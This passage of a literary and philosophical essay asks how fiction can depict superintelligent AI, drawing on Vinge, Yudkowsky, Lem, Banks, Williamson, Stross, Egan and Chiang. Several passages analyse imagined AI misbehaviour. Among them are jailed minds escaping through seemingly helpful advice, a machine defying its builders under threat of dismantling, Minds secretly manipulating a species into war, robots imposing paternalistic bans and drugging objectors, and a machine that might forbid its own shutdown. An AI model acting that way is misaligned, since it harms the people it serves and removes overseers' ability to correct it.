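This answers one version of the objection, that an author cannot know what it feels like to be superintelligent. Most authors do not know what it feels like to be a murderer either, but they can still write about one. The comparison with space travel does not answer a second version, because an author can write about a rocket without being able to build one but has to think of a brilliant plan in order to write it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the story of Sable, restates this problem as Vinge's Law, the rule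 that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Harris's own examples are consistent with it. He says that the hero of *Flowers for Algernon* reaches only the upper limit of existing human talents, and he expects no more than slight enhancements of people in reality.

A third version concerns the character's whole world. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) said that writers of technically careful science fiction increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but when they extrapolated from current technology, they now reached it within decades. Vinge's reason was that greater-than-human minds would take over invention and produce a world that present-day models do not fit.

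Vinge distinguished two kinds of greater mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks as people do, only faster. He argued that prisoners whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would surely, given years of their own time, come up with helpful advice that also happened to set them free. "Strong superhumanity" is more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind run very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence described the weak kind, although the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

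Although Vinge described an opaque wall across the future, he went on to say quite a lot about the strong kind of superhuman mind. Such minds would communicate far faster than speech allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, so that a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem. He argued that the ordinary frame of good and evil assumes separate, unchanging minds linked by limited communication, and that the new era would be too different to fit it. If he was right, the saviour and destroyer stories are both wrong about moral judgement, whatever else they say. Readers need not accept this, since there would still be an excellent case for calling it bad if such a mind killed people. But the passage does show that some things can be said about minds beyond Vinge's wall, and Yudkowsky has tried to say which.

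### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* gives a fuller version of the comparison of Sable with a strong chess program, using Deep Blue, the computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves. If they could have, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. But they knew it would try to win, and had reason to think it would succeed. Vingean uncertainty is the state of an observer who becomes less sure of a player's moves and more sure of the result as the player gets stronger.

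An observer can be much more confident about who will win a chess game than about which moves will be played. Suppose an observer has a 50 per cent chance of guessing each of Deep Blue's next 40 moves correctly, and the guesses are independent. The chance of getting all 40 right is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. The same observer might reasonably be 99 per cent sure that Deep Blue will beat an amateur.

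An observer's belief about who will win a chess game does not follow from their beliefs about each move, as an imaginary second player called RandomBlue shows. On every turn, the observer assigns a probability to each move open to Deep Blue. If the observer has no idea which of 20 legal moves it will choose, each gets 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

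The difference lies in how the moves came about. Write V(m) for Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after the move m. Apart from ties, it plays a move k only if

V(k) > V(j) for every other legal move j.

If Deep Blue plays a move that the observer gave a 1 per cent chance, the observer should conclude that the move is better than it looked, but if RandomBlue plays the same move, the observer should conclude that it is a blunder produced by chance. An observer with unlimited computing power could judge the move by following every possible line of play to its end, but people cannot do that, so they rely on what they know about the player.

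For a novelist, this means that Campbell was half right. An author may have good grounds for writing that the machine achieved its goal but still be unable to write the steps it took, and such steps make up most of a story.

The chess example also depends on knowing what the player wants. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he knows they will end up at the airport because the friend means to take him there. With a superintelligence, the goal is one of the things in dispute. An author who writes "it won" has already decided what it wanted, and the principle does not help with that decision.

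An observer can recognise a designer's skill without knowing the designer's goal. People who found a giant alien machine, for example, might see that its superconducting cables carried power efficiently and conclude that a capable designer had built it. Observers can also identify some limits on what a greater mind can do. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, a superintelligence cannot surprise a competent child by playing better, since the child already knows the best moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a chess program's moves may baffle a beginner, but the beginner can still be sure that it will not reach out and knock the board over.

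Physics also limits what a superintelligence could predict. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball machine, where the uncertainty about the ball's position grows roughly fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 244 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one as large as a disk. No amount of intelligence removes the initial error. Readers can therefore fault a story in which a machine calculates where the ball will be after 30 bounces, so the author can't give the machine any power they like. Readers could also object to a machine that foresees every detail of a war, provided that small errors grow in wars as they do in pinball.

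### Writing around the problem

Vinge concluded from his rejection letter that authors could keep the superhuman offstage or in disguise, or write about one who was still a child or had gone senile. Chiang's history of the subject describes more drastic methods. Beresford killed his prodigy before the boy could do much, and later authors killed theirs or returned them to an ordinary state. In Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John*, the superhumans hide, then found a colony, and finally choose to die rather than fight the rest of the world. Vinge later set novels in a galaxy where the laws of nature limit intelligence, more strictly towards the centre. These solutions make a story possible, usually by removing what the third premise requires the author to depict.

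Other devices keep the greater mind in the story. The simplest is to describe the people who live beside it. "Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang, 2000), a single page in *Nature*, imitates an editorial from a scientific journal of the future. The greater minds are "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form. They share their findings by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains cannot use. No human has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Human scientists now practise hermeneutics, the interpretation of metahuman work. Some decipher translations of metahuman papers, and others take metahuman devices apart to see how they work. A third group observes a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert, using a detector that metahumans also made and that human scientists do not understand.

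Chiang can work out what happens to journals, careers and families when the best science is out of reach without inventing a single metahuman theory. Parents who choose the therapy must either let the child join metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or keep the child out, which metahumans consider severe deprivation. Almost nobody chooses the therapy any more. The metahumans neither rescue humanity nor attack it, and people carry on with human culture but have a humbler view of it. Readers can examine all this because it concerns people and institutions they understand. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on the physicist's blog 4 gravitons, describes the scientists' situation as "oddly familiar".

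The familiarity has drawbacks. Chiang shows what it is like to depend on experts one cannot follow, but he says little about the experts themselves. His future is also peaceful partly because the editorial mentions, in a single sentence, an economy of abundance where humans and metahumans do not compete. A reader who doubts that sentence has few other reasons to believe in the peace. The speaker is also an editor trying to keep a journal alive, who may need to believe the cheerful claim that interpretation is as worthwhile as discovery.

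Stanisław Lem, the Polish author of *Solaris*, took the opposite course in *Golem XIV* and let the machine speak. Golem is built by an American military programme whose engineers try to make it loyal to the president and the national interest. It tells a meeting of experts that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it does not change its mind when they threaten to dismantle it. Much of the book consists of its lectures to human audiences. According to the passages Brown quotes, Golem has no personality of its own, though it can take one on for conversation, it does not want power, and the one trait it shares with people is curiosity.

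The lecture is a clever choice of form because lecturers simplify. If Golem seems no more profound than Lem himself, the reader can suppose that it is adjusting to its audience. Lem can therefore present a mind without most human motives and let the reader see how much of the destroyer story depends on those motives. He had argued the point directly in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), where he dismissed the revolt of the machines as a myth that projects human thinking onto them. But every idea in the lectures is Lem's, and the reader never sees the thoughts that Golem supposedly holds back. Lem also stipulated Golem's indifference to power. The Singularity Institute's argument about resources still applies, since a machine driven only by curiosity might want land for a very large telescope.

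An author can also spend longer on a problem than the character does. Larry Niven has remarked that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. In his novel *Protector* (1973), Jack Brennan changes into a being so intelligent that he sees the best course of action almost at once and feels he has little free will. Niven had to work out those courses of action at an ordinary pace. Yudkowsky lists other ways to make a character show more intelligence than the author used in writing it. The author can plant the materials for a solution in earlier chapters, choose only problems that the character can solve, and declare that a good idea works when it might well have failed in real life.

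This device can depict Vinge's weakly superhuman mind, but only briefly. At Vinge's figure of a million times human speed, the machine does three months of human thinking in about eight seconds, so an author who spends three months on a plan has matched only eight seconds of its thought. If the plot lasts a year, the machine has the equivalent of a million years to think of something better. Extra labour does not help with strong superhumanity, as Niven seems to have found, since he still considered superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write. The last of Yudkowsky's tricks also does some harm, because readers who watch one ingenious plan after another succeed may come to think that intelligence removes accidents. The pinball example gives them reason to doubt this.

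Writers can also give up on plot and look for better comparisons. Khan's 2015 essay *Towards a Poetics Of Artificial Superintelligence*, which she revised in 2020, offers a glossary of metaphors, including a hurricane, a star system, an architect, a swarm and scaffolding. The hurricane comes from Bostrom, who told an interviewer to think of an AI as a force of nature, strong and indifferent. Khan begins with a passage by the poet Jackie Wang, who visited a museum of aliens in Roswell and was disappointed that they all had two legs and two eyes. Wang complained that aliens could look like anything, but people had just changed the proportions of the human form. Khan thinks people picture AI in the same lazy way, as a clever person without feelings, and that this could be dangerous as well as dull.

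A metaphor carries over some features of a thing and suppresses others, so it can act as a frame in Entman's sense. People who think of a hurricane do not look for a motive or try to negotiate. They track it and board up the windows. This improves on the resentful robot, but an important difference is that a superintelligence, unlike a hurricane, might read people's plans for dealing with it. The comparison also leaves out the makers, since nobody makes a hurricane. Khan concedes in her revision that her first version left out politics. Her scaffolding metaphor includes the makers, as programmers who stand on the scaffolding and set goals for as long as they can. Khan hopes that none of her images is anthropomorphic, yet an architect, a sovereign and a search party are all human, which suggests that Wang was right about how hard anthropomorphism is to avoid.

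The glossary's metaphors are more useful together than any one is alone. Someone who compares superintelligence first to a hurricane and then to scaffolding has to ask whether people will be able to influence it while it develops. But nobody can ask a hurricane Finn's questions about ownership and toast. A metaphor can suggest an alternative picture, which someone else then has to work out in detail.

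The third premise therefore holds for part of the subject. Authors can depict in detail a greater mind's surroundings, its limits and the motives it lacks, and they can depict a fast mind for a few seconds at a time. But they cannot set out the reasoning of a mind better than theirs in kind, and readers should be suspicious of a novel that appears to do so.

### Whether the pictures improve the concept

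The fourth premise needs an account of how people can learn about the world from things that never happened. The philosopher Catherine Elgin bases hers on exemplification. A tailor's swatch exemplifies a cloth's colour and weave because it has those properties and draws attention to them. It does not exemplify its own size, so customers don't use it to judge how big the suit will be. Elgin thinks scientific models work similarly, which is why a strictly false idealisation can help people understand real things. She regards thought experiments as scientific fictions, and literary fictions as a kind of thought experiment.

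On this account, Chiang's story exemplifies dependence on knowledge that one cannot check, even though its gene therapy will probably never exist. A tailor can check a swatch against the cloth, but readers have no superintelligence to check the story against. Weinert (2017), in *Hypothetical, not Fictional Worlds*, objects to treating models as fictions because scientists can remove a model's idealisations. For example, they can add air resistance to a frictionless pendulum and compare the result with a real one. Nobody can do this with *Golem XIV*. Readers can therefore confirm that the feature a story exemplifies exists in cases they know, such as laypeople relying on physicists, but they need a separate argument that superintelligence would share it.

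Jerome Stolnitz made a more sweeping complaint in "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" (1992). If a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* tries to state what it teaches about people in general, the result is something like "pride and prejudice can keep attractive people apart", which readers already know. Stolnitz added that art, unlike the sciences, has no method of its own for confirming such truths. The philosopher Allan Hazlett writes that everyone except Plato agrees that people can acquire knowledge from fiction, but this overlooks Stolnitz.

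Stolnitz's method gives disappointing results here too. It reduces "Catching crumbs from the table" to "experts can be hard to follow", and *Golem XIV* to "a clever being need not be ambitious". Most people would accept both statements before reading either text. But people can accept a truth and fail to apply it. Someone who knows several brilliant, unambitious colleagues may still assume that a superintelligent machine will want to rule. A story that makes the reader notice this assumption improves their concept of superintelligence without adding a new general truth. This answers the charge of triviality, but not Stolnitz's point about confirmation.

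Another reply is that fiction teaches what is possible. The Occasional Informationist's *In praise of speculative, or even science, fiction* (2017) reports that Ben Blumson has argued this for science fiction in particular. The claim needs qualifying, because readers can enjoy a time-travel story for 300 pages without noticing that it contradicts itself. *Golem XIV* gives some reason to think that a superintelligence without ambition is conceivable, but it doesn't show whether engineers could build one.

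The evidence that stories have changed how anyone thinks about technology is mostly testimony. Finn's centre commissions stories and asks experts to respond to them. One of them, the legal scholar Ryan Calo, wrote that a story by Paolo Bacigalupi had shown him a connection in robotics law that "had never before occurred to me". This is what the fourth premise predicts, and it comes from a specialist who knew the existing arguments. But it is a single case, and Finn, who chose to report it, runs the programme. *AI 2027* makes a similar claim about its own scenario. In neither case was it possible to compare the result with what the same people would have noticed after spending as many hours on an essay.

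Essays can also reframe superintelligence. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by the engineer Eric Drexler for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, rejected the picture of a single machine with goals of its own. Drexler proposed that very advanced AI might take the form of many services, each of which performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some services could develop others. Good's feedback loop would still operate, but it would not need a central agent with goals of its own. Without using fiction, Drexler questioned the assumption that the saviour and destroyer stories share.

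The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* describes a November 2025 talk by E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research. Weyl said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of religions, democracies, corporations and cultures, all of which can do things individuals cannot. His example was the Japanese practice of Kaizen, in which factory workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process could improve their own part of it. He argued that engineers who picture AI as a separate machine build worse systems, because systems cut off from people lose the feedback that would keep them stable.

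Weyl's proposal changes the question from how to control a machine to how to connect machines with institutions. It also moves partly away from superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which requires superiority in almost every domain. A car company can build a car, which no employee could do alone, but it plays chess only as well as its best player and whatever software it has bought. Even so, Weyl produced a new picture from economics and history. He used "The Emperor's New Clothes" to explain common knowledge, the kind that everybody knows everybody else has, but a definition would have been enough.

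Reframing therefore does not require fiction. The Philosophers' Magazine's *What does philosophy contribute to the study of the mind* similarly concedes that other things could often do the job of invented examples in the philosophy of mind. The fourth premise is only that examining fictional pictures can help, so Drexler and Weyl do not refute it. But they make it harder to claim that fiction has special access to the subject.

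*Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology* (Uckelman, 2024) defends writing fiction, as distinct from reading it, as a way of doing philosophy. A writer of speculative fiction, unlike an essayist, can adopt a starting point without justifying it and then find out where it leads. Drexler had to give reasons for thinking that advanced AI could consist of services before readers would follow him further. A novelist could have started with a city that runs on such services and discovered, while writing, that two of them were working against each other. An essay would still be needed to examine whether that could happen.

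## Pictures of superintelligence other than saviour and destroyer

The saviour and destroyer stories usually share five assumptions about a superintelligence:

1. It is a single agent.
2. It has goals that people can name.
3. It cares about people, for good or ill.
4. People can understand it.
5. It stays apart from people, as a different kind of being.

The Singularity Institute's version of the destroyer story had already dropped the assumption about caring, since its machine has no grudge against anyone. Novelists have dropped the other assumptions too. The seven works discussed here appeared between 1949 and 2012, and Banerjee later used five of them as source material for futures written with language models. Some of the machines in these seven works are no smarter than people, so they are not superintelligences by Bostrom's definition, but they still add to the kinds of machine mind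 we can imagine.

The novelist Lois McMaster Bujold told Nautilus that the fiction part of science fiction "rewards maximizing drama, not sensible, prudent problem solving". Readers therefore have to distinguish the consequences of a book's premise from what its author needed for the plot.

### Many machines instead of one

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote nine novels about the Culture, a civilisation of about thirty trillion people with no money and no laws. Most live on enormous ring-shaped habitats, and many others on ships. Machines called Minds run both, and each Mind has its own name, temperament and opinions.

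In *Excession* (1996), the Culture encounters an object more powerful than anything it has met before. The Minds argue about it in long message exchanges. Some want to approach it with curiosity, while others secretly use it to lure the Affront, a cruel and expansionist species, into a war that the Affront will lose. The human characters have little influence on these events. In *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, Fetlińska treats the machines as the real protagonists and quotes the critic David Pattie, who wrote that the main plot goes on over the humans' heads.

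Designers of a single machine worry mainly about whether its goals are right. If there are many machines, they also have to ask whether some could hide a plan from the rest, whether the others would tell anyone if they found out, and whether people could follow a dispute between the machines.

In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay posted to an internet newsgroup, Banks (1994) explains how the Culture makes decisions. Anyone may propose a vote on any issue, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. A Hub, the machine that runs a habitat, usually carries out the result, and humans take turns as liaison officers. One of the Culture's few strict rules is that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have.

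The Culture's members each have one vote, but they are not equally powerful. Banks also writes that starships do not need humans to run them, and that the humans aboard are "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Even the most arrogant ship, he adds, pretends to listen when its guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* says that the Minds govern. Readers can therefore ask how much a vote matters if the machine that carries out the result could ignore it. Banks also describes what happens when an AI turns out badly. The Culture offers it a choice between redesign, a smaller role and exile under supervision.

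The premise of many Minds with different opinions explains their disagreements and conspiracies, but not their goodwill. Banks attributes the goodwill to their design: other AIs make them want to live, seek experience and understanding, and enjoy thinking. He argues that such an AI would find filling the universe with copies of itself mad and, worse, boring. If a machine tried it anyway, he adds, more balanced minds would probably stop it. This last argument requires many machines, and it fails if the fanatical one becomes powerful while the others are still weak.

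A contented society produces little conflict, so Banks found it at the Culture's borders, where a secret service called Special Circumstances interferes in other civilisations. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Minds manoeuvre a champion game-player into the tournament by which a brutal empire chooses its ruler, and the empire collapses. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) compares this to neoliberal imperialism. *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, another study of the series, notes that scholars have mostly classed the Culture as either a utopia or an empire, and calls this a false dilemma. Either way, those scholars are judging how a society with superintelligent machines treats outsiders, a question that does not come up in a story about one machine and one humanity.

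### A machine with no plans of its own

Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965) is a collection of comic tales about Trurl and Klapaucius, rival inventors who are both robots. They build machines of almost unlimited power to serve kings, earn money or annoy each other. In one tale, Trurl makes a machine that can produce anything whose name begins with the letter n. Klapaucius, hoping to make it fail, tells it to make Nothing. The machine starts removing things from the universe, one kind after another, until the terrified Klapaucius begs it to stop. It stops, but it cannot restore most of what it removed, because it can only make things whose names begin with n.

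The danger came from an order that Klapaucius gave as a joke. The machine wants nothing from anyone, so inspecting it would not have revealed a dangerous goal. An engineer who takes the tale seriously would ask who is allowed to give a system orders, how it should handle a poorly thought-out order, and whether it can undo its actions. The machine's literal obedience follows from Lem's premise that it has great power and no judgement, while the last-minute rescue is there because the universe has to survive for the next tale.

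In another tale, Klapaucius looks for beings who have reached the highest possible level of development. He expects marvels but finds them lying about doing nothing. They had tried to make other species happy, but the results were so bad that they gave up. The tale makes fun of saviour stories and challenges the assumption that more intelligence always means bigger projects.

The collection also includes an electronic poet. Trurl prepares to build it by reading thousands of tons of poetry, then decides that he must simulate the whole history that produced poets. Brown thinks the tale anticipates language models. *Science fiction hasn't prepared us to imagine machine learning* (Underwood, 2021) argues that such models do not fit the familiar plots. Underwood writes that news stories offer readers either a helpful servant or an antagonist like HAL, but that a language model does not express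 an intention when it produces a sentence. He compares the model to Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds an infinite number of books that nobody has read. A person can explore such a library without having to negotiate with it.

When Underwood wrote, language models tended to drift off topic after a few paragraphs, and he thought autonomous AI might be decades away. Developers have since trained models to carry out long tasks as agents, so goals matter again. His comparison still helps to explain where those goals came from, because the library existed first and developers added the goals during later training.

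### Too much care, and very little

Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids* (1949) grew out of his story "With Folded Hands" (1947). An inventor who has seen a terrible war builds robots, the humanoids, and gives them one rule, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They spread from planet to planet, end war and do all the work. They also forbid people to drive, use sharp tools or do dangerous science. If people are unhappy about this, the humanoids treat that as another kind of harm and give them a drug called euphoride.

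In the usual stories, people's fate depends on the machine's attitude to them, but Jack Williamson's humanoids care about people perfectly and still cause trouble because of the rule they follow. It tells them to obey people and guard them from harm, which conflict whenever somebody wants to do something risky, and the humanoids always choose to guard. Making them kinder would not help, and neither would stating the same goal more exactly. Somebody would have to decide which risks people may take and who may refuse protection. Developers face a small version of this problem whenever they choose which requests an assistant should decline for the user's own good.

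The humanoids' bans follow from their rule, but their complete victory depends on other choices Williamson made. He connects all the humanoids to one central machine, which nobody can reach or reprogram, and gives people no parliament or rival product that might limit them. He also gives the resistance psychic powers, a subject the editor John W. Campbell had encouraged him to explore. By the end the humanoids have altered the mind of Forester, the scientist who fought them, and he approves of them. Readers cannot tell whether he has learned something or lost the ability to object. That uncertainty does follow from the premise, because a machine that can change what people want can always make them satisfied.

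Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003) depicts a superintelligence that takes very little interest in people. In the twenty-first century, the Eschaton emerges from the world's computer networks and scatters most of humanity across thousands of light years. It leaves a message saying that it is not their god, is descended from them, and has one commandment: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone." This forbids using time travel to alter the past from which the Eschaton came, but people who obey can otherwise live however they like.

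One group founds the New Republic, a police state that resembles tsarist Russia. The Festival, a travelling swarm of machines and uploaded minds, arrives at one of its colonies and offers the inhabitants whatever they want in exchange for stories and information. The colony's economy and government collapse within weeks. The Republic sends a war fleet on a course that uses time travel to get it there earlier than normal travel would allow. The Eschaton responds by having Martin Springfield, an engineer who secretly works for it, interfere with the ships' timing, rather than by destroying the fleet.

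The Eschaton's single prohibition suggests that engineers, instead of teaching a machine everything people value, could look for the shortest list of things a powerful system would have to prevent. The fate of the colony suggests one problem with this approach, which is that a system with a short list may leave people alone without keeping them safe. The Eschaton does nothing to protect the colonists from the Festival, whose gifts do not break its rule.

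If time travel were possible, a mind that depended on a particular past would have good reason to protect it. In the novel, this doesn't restrict most people, since few of them can travel through time. Real machines depend on electricity, chips and their owners' decisions, so a machine that protected its existence as firmly as the Eschaton might forbid people to switch it off or build a competitor. People would find that much harder to live with. The secret agent is there for the sake of the plot, since Stross would have had no spy story if the Eschaton had simply stopped the fleet.

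Other authors go further and imagine beings with no interest in people at all. Gray's *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* opens with Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's *Roadside Picnic* (1972), in which aliens stop on Earth for two days, ignore everybody and leave. People then risk their lives to collect the strange objects the aliens left behind, which may be litter.

### A mind nobody can read

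In Lem's *Solaris* (1961), scientists have spent about a century studying a planet covered by a single living ocean. The planet circles two suns, so its orbit should be unstable, but the ocean corrects it. The ocean also builds structures larger than cities, which the scientists have named and classified without finding out what any of them is for. They have filled a library with theories but have not agreed on one.

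Kris Kelvin, a psychologist, arrives at the research station and finds one colleague dead and the other two terrified. Soon Harey, a former lover who killed herself years earlier, appears in his cabin. The ocean has made her from his memories. She can talk, she loves him, and she gradually realises that she is not the woman he remembers. Kelvin and his colleagues never learn whether the ocean meant her as a gift, a torment, an experiment or nothing at all. They beam a recording of Kelvin's brain activity into the ocean, and after that no new visitors come. Harey asks to be destroyed, and one of the scientists does it, but Kelvin stays at the station, no longer sure what he is waiting for.

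Turing Church's *Strange consciousness* suggests that future superintelligent AI could resemble the ocean, and points out that the visitors would pass the Turing test while the ocean would fail. Similarly, a chatbot user can have a fluent conversation with a character that a language model produces from human writing, but the conversation does not reveal how the model produced it. Researchers may understand the character fairly well but hardly understand the machinery. Unlike Kelvin, however, they can measure the model's internal activity.

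In Lem's *Solaris*, the frustrated scientists and their pile of theories follow from the premise of an unreadable mind, but the visitors don't, because a mind with no known interest in people had no particular reason to make Harey. Lem needed something to happen on the station, and a love story gave readers someone to care about. He did not want it to dominate the book, and later complained about the films, saying that the book was about meeting a being "that is neither human nor humanoid".

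The picture also has a practical weakness. If no behaviour counts as evidence of what a mind wants, nobody can say what to do about it, and the scientists mostly record their failure. Turing Church notes that Lem leaves open whether the ocean is intelligent or merely has a strange metabolism. People deciding whether to connect a system to a power grid cannot leave such a question open, but they could check, as Lem does, whether the purpose they see in a machine is one they have projected onto it.

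### Minds that begin as people or grow up among them

Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) takes place around 2050, when rich people can have their brains scanned and continue after death as Copies, programs that think and feel as they did. Computing power is expensive, so even a well-funded Copy runs about 17 times slower than a living person, and poorer Copies run more slowly still. A Copy can also edit its own mind. One of them, Peer, gives himself a consuming passion for carving table legs and later replaces it with another.

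Egan's Copies are machine minds that used to be people, so people and machines are no longer opposing sides. Copies also make agents hard to count. If somebody runs the same program twice, there may be one mind or two, and there is no obvious rule for what each owes the other. Developers already run many instances of the same language model at once, so they can ask whether the instances should share a memory, and whether a mistake by one should count against all of them. Egan's slow, poor Copies also raise a question about money, because whoever pays for the computers decides how fast they live.

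All this follows from minds that run as software, but the main plot depends on a much stronger assumption, the dust theory. Paul Durham, who has experimented on Copies of himself, concludes that a mind's successive states need no computer to connect them, because the pattern can assemble itself out of events scattered across the universe like dust. He sells rich Copies a place in a city that will continue forever after its computer has stopped, and in the novel he turns out to be right. Inside the city, creatures evolve that reject the idea that anyone made their world. They find a better theory of their own, and the city starts to fall apart because its laws give way to theirs. This is a wonderfully strange answer to the question of who controls a creation, but it works only if the dust theory is true, and Egan later argued that the real universe is too orderly for that.

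Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) presents artificial minds as commercial products. A company called Blue Gamma hires Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, to train "digients", artificial creatures that live in a virtual world and learn as young children do. The company sells them as pets. Customers eventually lose interest and Blue Gamma closes, but Ana and a few other owners keep their digients running. Then the virtual world goes out of fashion. Moving the digients to a newer one would cost more than the owners have, and one of the few offers to fund the move comes from a company that wants to sell copies of the digients as sexual partners.

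The usual stories begin with a finished mind, and the only question is what it will do. Chiang's digients keep developing, and their character depends on years of attention from particular people. Their survival depends on software that somebody has to maintain. Readers can take the same concerns to real systems and ask who has a duty to keep an old one running, whether it can consent to being copied, and what happens to users' attachment when a company closes. Stories like Skynet's rarely raise these questions about care, which would be ordinary for a vet or a school.

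Chiang also uses the story to argue against the intelligence explosion. Some owners leave their digients alone in a simulation that runs much faster than real time, hoping that they will develop a civilisation, but the digients turn feral. Ana concludes that nobody can compress experience, and that twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years to teach. This is true of digients because Chiang chose to write about software that works that way, so the story does not establish it for AI in general. Developers have since made fluent language models in far less than twenty years, without raising each one from infancy, by using text from people who had grown up at the usual speed. Ana may still be right about judgement or loyalty, which are harder to learn from text.

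### The seven works against the five assumptions

| Work | One agent | Goals people can name | Cares for good or ill | People can understand it | Stays apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Solaris* | Kept | Dropped | Dropped: nobody can tell | Dropped | Mostly kept |
| *The Cyberiad* | Dropped | Dropped: it waits for orders | Dropped | Kept | Dropped: the inventors are robots |
| *The Humanoids* | Kept | Kept | Changed: the care does the damage | Kept | Kept |
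| *Singularity Sky* | Kept | Kept, but only one is public | Mostly dropped | In part | Kept, though it descends from people |
| *Permutation City* | Dropped | Changed: minds can edit theirs | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| The Culture novels | Dropped | Kept | Kept | In part | Dropped |
| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | Dropped | Kept | Changed: people must care for it | Kept | Dropped |

Several entries are debatable, especially for *The Cyberiad*, whose machines differ from tale to tale, but the books that make machine minds most like members of a family or a society often make them less intelligent. Egan's Copies and Chiang's digients are easy to live beside partly because they do not outthink anybody. The Culture novels are the main exception, which Banks achieves by not showing readers most of what the Minds think.

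### Whether the pictures changed anyone's question

A picture of superintelligence passes the hardest test only if someone who studies or builds AI asked a different question because of it and left a record of this. Appearing first in a novel is not enough, since two people can have the same idea independently.

Neighbouring fields provide some of the best evidence. In another tale from *The Cyberiad*, Trurl gives an exiled tyrant a box containing a miniature kingdom, so that he can oppress its artificial subjects without hurting anyone. Klapaucius objects that subjects who behave in every respect as if they are suffering really do suffer. Will Wright has named the tale as an inspiration for his computer game *SimCity* (1989). Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, who were interested in Klapaucius's objection, reprinted the tale in *The Mind's I* (1981), their anthology about minds and machines.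 The physicist Max Tegmark cited *Permutation City* in a 2003 article on parallel universes, though his own argument came from physics.

The evidence from AI research is weaker. *The Humanoids* raised the now serious question of whether helpful machines could leave people unable to run their own lives, but when the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed it in *Human Compatible* (2019), he turned to E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" and the film *WALL-E*. In 1950, sixty years before Chiang's novella, Alan Turing proposed educating a machine like a child. *Solaris* gives readers a memorable comparison but not a research question, and *Singularity Sky* seems to have no similar record.

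Banks has the most prominent readers. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and xAI, has called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and Nautilus reports that he named three of SpaceX's landing drones after ships in the Culture novels. Jeff Bezos of Amazon calls Banks a huge personal favourite, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose *The Player of Games* for his book club. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described the series as formative and as "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Boucher and McAvan, who collected most of these statements, also list Sam Altman of OpenAI as a declared admirer in their summary, but in the body of their article commentators, rather than Altman himself, connect him with the Culture.

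Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses Banks's Culture series at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits AI might bring. In a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), he says the Culture's values win because they are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". Boucher and McAvan give his reason as the use of AI to cut short competition and violence, but the reason he states is about fairness and cooperation, so he took more from Banks than the machines. Still, he brings in the Culture after making his case, to illustrate it. Continuations' *machina deus* reads the essay less charitably, as a longing to submit to gods.

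The common objection is that these executives adopted Banks's machines but not his politics. Banks was a socialist who wrote that a planned economy could be both more productive and more moral than a market, provided citizens took a decisive part in setting its goals. His Culture has no private fortunes. Blood Knife observes that the Culture would seek out and disempower a Bezos or a Musk. Banks's essay broadly supports this, since in it the Culture diverts its megalomaniacs into elaborate games and follows any who leave to rule a backward planet. Lit Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* adds that Musk has called himself a socialist, though not the kind who moves resources to less productive people.

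Boucher and McAvan go further, arguing that the novels give executives respectable language for excusing lost jobs and weaker democracy now with the promise of a benevolent future, much as Special Circumstances excuses its dirty tricks. They describe the fiction as a ready-made justification and do not claim that Banks caused any of this. If they are right, the books have helped executives defend what they were already doing without changing the questions they ask. Some of the evidence is weak, though. Boucher and McAvan infer from the name of Musk's family office, Excession, that he sees himself as a superior intellect manipulating everyone else, but he may have chosen the name simply because he liked the book.

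Defenders reply that the critics have misread Banks. *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, says that Musk and Bezos understand him better than their critic does. *The Endless Lives of Iain M. Banks* (2013) similarly finds fundamentally libertarian ideals in the series, although Banks said he despised American libertarianism. The libertarian reading has some basis, because a society without a state or laws would appeal to a libertarian. But the Culture has also abolished money, and admirers who keep only the absence of a state have changed Banks's design.

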